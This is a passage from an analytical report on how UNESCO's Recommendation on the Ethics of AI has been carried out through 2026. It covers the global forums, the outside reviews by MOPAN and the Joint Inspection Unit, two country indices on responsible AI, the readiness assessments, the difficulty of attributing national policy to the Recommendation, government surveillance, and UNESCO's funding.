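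The second Bangkok network is for civil society organisations and universities. Globethics expected the network's members to share research, bring in regional perspectives and help shape international AI standards. They could give UNESCO criticism that is independent of governments if they publish their own findings about their countries as well as contributing to UNESCO's work.

### Riyadh, September 2026

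Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth forum, organised by SDAIA, from 14 to 17 September 2026. Beforehand, Ajel News' *Global focus on UNESCO AI ethics forum set for Riyadh in 2026* (2026) mentioned ministers and experts from 194 countries. About 60 ministers and international representatives actually attended, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), a story by Senegal's state news agency. *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), an Arabic report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives a total of 1,200 participants.

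At the opening, Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, spoke of growing concern about AI safety and the effect of data centres on energy and water supplies.

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, gave the most detailed account of implementation, describing the host country's work. He cited a data protection law from 2021, ethics principles from 2022 that he described as consistent with the Recommendation, and a national framework for managing AI risks from 2026. He also said that more than a million people had received basic AI training. The data protection law probably did not result from the Recommendation, which UNESCO adopted only at the end of November 2021. The later measures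 more plausibly did, but a host's opening speech is weak evidence that the Recommendation caused them.

The forum's main product was a declaration from a closed ministerial session on Tuesday 15 September. The forum officially opened that day and had two more days of sessions to come, so the declaration could not draw on most of what participants discussed. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh, announced it together. The Saudi newspaper Alyaum's *بيان دولي من الرياض يدعو لتعزيز التعاون في تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) also describes it as a joint statement by those three. The story on allAfrica lists no governments as signatories, so the declaration should not be treated as a new promise by 60 states.

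The declaration reaffirms the Recommendation as a common framework and stresses that states should keep building on it. It calls for closer international cooperation, attention to developing countries, particularly in Africa, and narrower gaps in access to AI infrastructure. Its most specific request is that UNESCO do more to help members write national strategies using UNESCO's tools. The allAfrica story covers these points in some detail but mentions no deadline, numerical target or sum of money.

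| Forum | Promise or launch | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Prague, 2022 | RAM | Chile finished before the next forum; over 70 countries taking part by November 2025 |
| Prague, 2022 | EIA | UNESCO still testing it in November 2025 |
| Kranj, 2024 | Pledge by eight organisations | Unclear; the 2026 company study gives only broad averages |
| Kranj, 2024 | Online observatory | Running by November 2024; holds readiness reports |
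| Bangkok, 2025 | Network of AI supervisory authorities | Saudi Arabia joined; effect on supervision unknown |
| Bangkok, 2025 | Network of civil society and universities | No mention in Xinhua's or allAfrica's reports from Riyadh |
| Riyadh, 2026 | Declaration | Too recent to judge |

UNESCO has done best with the things it could build itself, such as the RAM and the observatory, which governments use. Results have been weaker where others had to change what they do, as with the companies that signed in Kranj.

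### The reports that states owe UNESCO

A country can skip the forums or decline a readiness assessment, but it is still formally required to report. State reports could therefore cover the roughly 120 members that had not begun a readiness assessment by November 2025. There is hardly any other common source on what those countries have done.

Little of the reporting cycle is documented. The General Conference, which meets every two years, sets the timetable. Its session in late 2025, four years after the adoption, was the natural occasion for a first consolidated report, in which UNESCO would summarise states' replies. Xinhua and allAfrica, covering the Riyadh forum ten months later, mention neither such a report nor the number of states that have replied, although a forum in the Recommendation's fifth year would have been an obvious place to announce that number.

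UNESCO has usually described the spread of implementation with a different number, the count of countries applying the RAM. This count can rise while most member states do nothing, because it covers only the countries that take part. A count of state reports would also have a weakness, because governments would be describing their own conduct. Even so, a list of the states that did not reply would be informative and easy for UNESCO to publish.

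### Measuring progress, or announcing new work

Organisers have repeatedly promised an evaluation. The Prague forum was meant to take stock, and the Bangkok forum to assess progress. Before Riyadh, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026) called the fifth anniversary "an opportunity to take stock of the global progress made". After Bangkok, though, IRCAI described that forum as a platform to "highlight" progress, which, unlike an assessment, can leave out the countries where nothing happened.

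On the available evidence, the forums have mainly announced new work. Each produced a tool, a pledge, a network or a declaration, but none produced figures that the next forum updated. The Bangkok forum came closest to measuring progress, with sessions on RAM results, but those were mostly first assessments, which describe a country's starting point.

The forums are meant to help countries share knowledge and experience across regions as they develop AI policies, rules and institutions, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO's case for them doesn't depend on measurement. Khaled El-Enany, who succeeded Azoulay as Director-General, said before the Riyadh forum that no country alone can make governance keep up with AI, Al Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia* reported. The argument is reasonable,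 because governments are at very different stages and an official writing a first AI law can save a lot of time by talking to someone who has already tried.

Peer learning of this kind is plausible, and Chile may be an example. Its undersecretary attended the launch of the RAM in Prague, and within a year Chile became the first country to complete it. But Chile had its own reasons to revise its AI policy, so the meeting may have made no difference. Much of the exchange also happens in closed sessions like the one Berdaï attended, where outsiders cannot see who learned what. Regulators could provide evidence by stating, when they publish a new rule, which other country's rule they adapted and where they came across it.

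## What outside reviewers have concluded, 2024 to 2026

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is something the programme produces, such as a readiness report. An outcome is a change that results from the output, such as a law that a government would not otherwise have passed. Impact is how that change affects people. If Chile's AI bill became law and someone used it to overturn an unfair automated decision, that would be an impact. UNESCO could claim some credit if its advice had shaped the relevant clause.

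None of the main outside reviews from 2024 to 2026 establishes what impact the Recommendation has had. MOPAN (2025), a network of donor governments that assesses the international organisations its members fund, had evidence mostly on outputs. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit examined how UNESCO runs itself. Two independent indices score countries on their laws, policies and, to some extent, practices. These could be outcomes of the Recommendation, but the scores do not show whether they are.

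### What UNESCO knows about its own results

MOPAN had assessed UNESCO once before, in 2019. For the new report, its team drew on 282 documents, interviewed 156 people and surveyed UNESCO's partners, a third of whom replied. It rated UNESCO on 12 indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 4. All four indicators for results scored 3.00, which counts as satisfactory. The scores cover everything UNESCO does, from schools to ocean science, and do not include a separate score for AI ethics.

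MOPAN praised UNESCO's "considerable foresight" in taking up AI early, and listed the Recommendation among the standards that show UNESCO's influence on policy. The evidence for that influence is weaker than the praise suggests. MOPAN's results chapter mentions tools, the Global Forum and a "Group of Friends" of the Recommendation with over 80 member states, all of which are outputs. It also says that more than 12 member states, five of them in Africa, "are putting conditions in place" to implement the text.

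Those 12 or so states, about 6% of UNESCO's members, are the closest MOPAN comes to reporting an outcome, but it doesn't name them or explain what the conditions are. In November 2024 more than 55 countries were already taking part in the RAM, so either most of them had barely begun or the two counts used different definitions. Nearly all the finished readiness reports came out after MOPAN stopped collecting documents at the end of April 2024.

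MOPAN gave UNESCO some praise but found that it had no outcome-level indicators, so it could not systematically track what its work changed. MOPAN had found the same gap in 2019, and UNESCO acknowledged it in its 2024 results report. UNESCO reported meeting almost all its output targets, but some projects had no written explanation of how their outputs were supposed to lead to wider change. MOPAN calls this gap the "missing middle".

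UNESCO's strategy for 2022 to 2029 has nine intended "outcomes". The one closest to AI ethics is to "develop ethical standards, norms and frameworks for action", which UNESCO could achieve by publishing documents, even if no government acted on them.

UNESCO's regular budget paid for no dedicated monitoring and evaluation staff in the field offices or in the executive offices of the programme sectors. This makes it harder to check later what a government did with the recommendations in its readiness report.

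UNESCO's Evaluation Office could do some of this. MOPAN judged it independent and sufficiently funded, and the office publishes all its corporate evaluations, including those on the response to COVID-19 and the climate strategy. MOPAN says it drew on all relevant evaluations but cites none in its passages on AI, so the office had probably not evaluated the AI ethics programme by April 2024. An evaluation now could examine at least eleven finished readiness reports.

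The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026) was designed to assess governance, finance, staffing and oversight, not to judge the AI ethics programme. None of its 13 formal recommendations concerns AI. The inspector's team interviewed 149 people, ran five surveys and visited UNESCO's offices in Paris and Dakar between April and August 2025.

Goitsemang found many vacancies, particularly in the field offices, and uneven coordination between those offices and headquarters, which have to organise readiness assessments together. UNESCO also had no central system for tracking the decisions of its governing bodies. Such a system could help with the reports that states must submit on the Recommendation.

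UNESCO welcomed the review in its *Management Response* but noted that many of the proposed reforms were already part of its own programme, UNESCO80. It promised a digital platform for tracking decisions, "within available resources". The Executive Board discussed the review in April 2026 and asked for a consolidated progress report in autumn 2027. The Joint Inspection Unit has since called the Board's decision a clear example of how its recommendations can support reform. That assessment is a little early, since much of what the Board requested has yet to happen.

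The Board approved a merger of the Social and Human Sciences sector, which is responsible for the Recommendation, with Natural Sciences. It is too soon to tell whether AI ethics will gain or lose from sharing a sector with a much larger programme.

### Scoring countries on responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in Cape Town on 8 July, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The think tank explains in its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, that its researchers built measurable indicators from international commitments, including the Recommendation and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They then hired one local expert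 in each of 135 countries to gather evidence for the period from November 2023 to September 2025.

Countries scored about 35 out of 100 on average, and Norway scored highest at 74.66. Where countries had a law, policy or guideline on a topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. They counted budgets, institutions and consultations as implementation, so even the measures counted as implemented may not have helped anyone yet.

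The Recommendation has policy areas on the environment and gender. Only 27% of countries had any framework for AI's environmental effects, and most of those frameworks were non-binding. 55 countries addressed gender, with evidence of implementation in 24. The Recommendation also asks for public disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses, but only 18% of countries required it.

The index's strengths are that it uses local researchers and distinguishes between having a policy and implementing it. But each country has only one expert, so a score may partly reflect how thorough that person was and how much the government publishes. The editions are also difficult to compare. The first covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC, the Canadian research funder that helped pay for it, and the second distinguishes more clearly between policy and implementation.

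The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, has published the AI and Democratic Values Index every year since 2021. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. The 2026 edition covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages. CAIDP's director described that edition's method and main results in slides for a talk in Toronto in May 2026 (Rotenberg, 2026, in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*).

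CAIDP sorts countries into five tiers using 12 metrics, one of which is whether they are implementing the Recommendation. This makes it the more direct measure of the two, but it is somewhat circular. Rotenberg describes countries as implementing the Recommendation "through" the RAM, whereas an assessment only identifies what a country still has to do. Governments can raise their scores on several other metrics by endorsing a text, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which CAIDP campaigned for. The slides also list public participation twice among the 12 metrics, so at least one entry is probably a mistake.

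The two indices agree on Norway but differ considerably on some other countries:

| Country | Global Index on Responsible AI, score out of 100 | AI and Democratic Values Index, tier (I is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.7 | I |
| France | 70.3 | II |
| Netherlands | 69.6 | I |
| Japan | 55.7 | I |
| Canada | 55.2 | I |
| United States | 53.3 | III |
| China | 43.6 | IV |

Canada and the United States are less than two points apart in one index but two tiers apart in CAIDP's. CAIDP moved the United States down mainly because its government had withdrawn from international commitments and revoked an earlier executive order on AI. A government that wanted to show it was following the Recommendation could cite whichever index rated it more favorably.

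### The RAM as a diagnosis

Researchers have written about the RAM mainly to explain what kind of tool it is. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) developed a way to score the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. They tie each score to a particular provision and record the date they stopped collecting documents, so that readers can check it. They describe the RAM as a national process for diagnosis and policy dialogue. It has no fixed rubric for comparing countries' policies.

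Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the RAM's breadth matters, because governance depends on more than formal policy. Their own scores are also limited because they measure what a policy provides on paper, not whether anyone enforces it. A ministry deciding what to do next may well learn more from a readiness report, but an outsider comparing Chile with India would need something like their method.

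*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the main African critique of readiness measures, but it does not cover the RAM. It reviewed indices and frameworks from Stanford University, the Brookings Institution, the consultancy Oxford Insights and the technology company Cisco, among others. It found that Stanford's 2023 index covered only 16 of the African Union's 55 members. Oxford Insights covered 52, but its open data indicator relied on a source with data for just 23 African states. The others received a zero, as if they had no open data, which lowered their overall scores.

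Diallo and colleagues also found that some scores did not reflect what governments were doing. Mauritius was the highest-ranked African country in the Oxford Insights index, yet its data rules had weaknesses that its data score did not capture. Kenya scored lower on governance, although its government had put considerable effort into encouraging AI. The researchers called for more targeted, qualitative assessments that look at a country's laws and circumstances.

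The RAM is much closer to that than the indices are, and it avoids false zeros because teams can leave questions blank. Some of the criticism could still apply, though, because the international datasets it uses also have gaps.

Angola's results differ widely between assessments. Oxford Insights gave it 24.77 out of 100 in 2022 and ranked it 163rd in the world, while its 2026 RAM produced the 83% mentioned above. Angola is also not among the six African countries that scored above the average in the Global Index on Responsible AI. The first two figures are four years apart, but most of the difference probably comes from what each one measures.

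### Separating UNESCO's influence from everyone else's

Better AI laws in countries with readiness reports would not prove that the reports worked, because a government that volunteers for the RAM is probably already interested in regulating AI. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, Chile scored 61.91, second in Latin America, and Egypt scored 41.26, second in Africa. But Egypt launched its report in September 2025, the last month for which the index's researchers collected evidence, so its score can hardly be a result of the report.

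India is a similar case. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the government issued AI governance guidelines and the rules for its data protection act in November 2025, three months before the launch of the country's readiness report. The consultations for the report had been running for over a year by then and may have influenced officials, but the finished report came too late to affect the guidelines or the rules.

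Changes over time are also hard to attribute to the RAM. Between the two editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average number of topics that Global South countries covered in their frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7, and the RAM was spreading through many of these countries in the same years. But the average in the Global North rose by more, from 8.2 to 11.1, and all the countries with known RAM findings are in the Global South, so governments clearly had other reasons to write AI policy.

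Several frameworks besides UNESCO's Recommendation may be shaping national AI policies. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of European Union rules to spread to other parts of the world, and expect the EU's AI Act to have an influence like that of its data protection law. The OECD's principles have also gained influence. The African Union published a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and by July 2025 about 13 African countries had strategies or draft policies of their own.

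Similar wording does not show where an idea came from. The African Union's strategy draws on Ubuntu, as the Recommendation does, but Ubuntu is an African philosophy that African governments already knew. A Nigerian bill requires transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, which are in the Recommendation and in many other texts. Okolo and Raji point out that the bill has no provisions on sustainability, one of the Recommendation's ten principles. If the drafters used the Recommendation, they did not follow it closely.

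National politics can also outweigh any international text. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, shortly before its government issued an executive order on AI safety and civil rights. A new president revoked the order in January 2025, though the Recommendation had not changed.

Peru may be a clearer example of influence. Rotenberg lists it among five countries with major new AI laws and gives "UNESCO RAM implementation" as one of the law's key provisions. A single line in a slide is weak evidence, but researchers could follow it up by comparing drafts of the law from before and after the assessment and asking officials why they changed particular clauses.

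A broader test would compare countries that completed the RAM early with countries that had volunteered but were still waiting. This would remove some of the bias, because both groups wanted an assessment. But donors may have favoured the more promising countries for the early rounds, so researchers would need to know how donors chose.

### Surveillance after the Recommendation

The best recent evidence on whether states respect paragraph 26, the clause against social scoring and mass surveillance, again comes from the Global Center on AI Governance. Its researchers found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of 135 countries. They collected this evidence two to four years after the Recommendation was adopted. They also documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. UNESCO has cited Kenya's RAM findings, among others.

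Misuse by these 35 governments did not necessarily breach paragraph 26. The Center names surveillance as an example of misuse, but does not specify in its summary of the results how many of the 35 practised it, or on what scale. The true number of countries with some misuse is probably higher than 35, because few governments have to disclose their AI systems, and a researcher in a repressive state may be unable to find evidence or afraid to report it.

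CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, surveyed activists and organisations. It reports that, as AI surveillance has spread, people in civil society feel monitored, unsafe and more afraid to take part in public life. These perceptions don't establish which governments are watching whom, but the belief that they are being watched can discourage people from protesting even when it is mistaken.

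This evidence shows that many governments have used AI in ways that conflict with the Recommendation's principles. It doesn't show whether mass surveillance has increased since 2021, because nobody measured it in the same way when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. Neither the Center nor CIVICUS reports a case of a government closing a surveillance programme and citing paragraph 26 as a reason, which would be good evidence of compliance.

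Prabhakar and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including social scoring, and that these prohibitions have applied since February 2025. If an EU government stopped one of these practices, it would be hard to credit UNESCO's Recommendation, because a binding law with penalties is a much more likely reason to stop than a voluntary text.

### Money, and the American withdrawal

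UNESCO has little money for carrying out the Recommendation. Its Social and Human Sciences sector received 5.4% of the programme budget in 2022–2023, according to MOPAN, or about $59 million over two years, while Education received 48.2%. AI ethics is only part of the sector's work, so its share was smaller.

Governments and other donors also make voluntary contributions, all of which are earmarked. In 2022–2023, 59% of this money was for specific projects and the rest for broader programmes. Half the projects that donors funded through trust arrangements were worth less than $250,000. MOPAN warned that UNESCO risked becoming a "project factory", whose staff chase small grants that match donors' priorities. Staff hired with project money can have contracts only as long as the project. Because the RAM depends heavily on donors, the person who coordinated an assessment may have left by the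 time the government acts on it.

The regular budget is about to shrink as well. When the United States rejoined in 2023, it agreed to pay 22% of that budget and to gradually pay off about $619 million in arrears. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw again, effective 31 December 2026.

UNESCO also lost the American contribution in 2011, and the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN) found that the resulting cuts fell disproportionately on administrative and corporate functions. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) may be fairly well protected this time, because outside donors pay for much of it. UNESCO could therefore keep producing readiness reports but have even fewer staff to check whether governments follow them.
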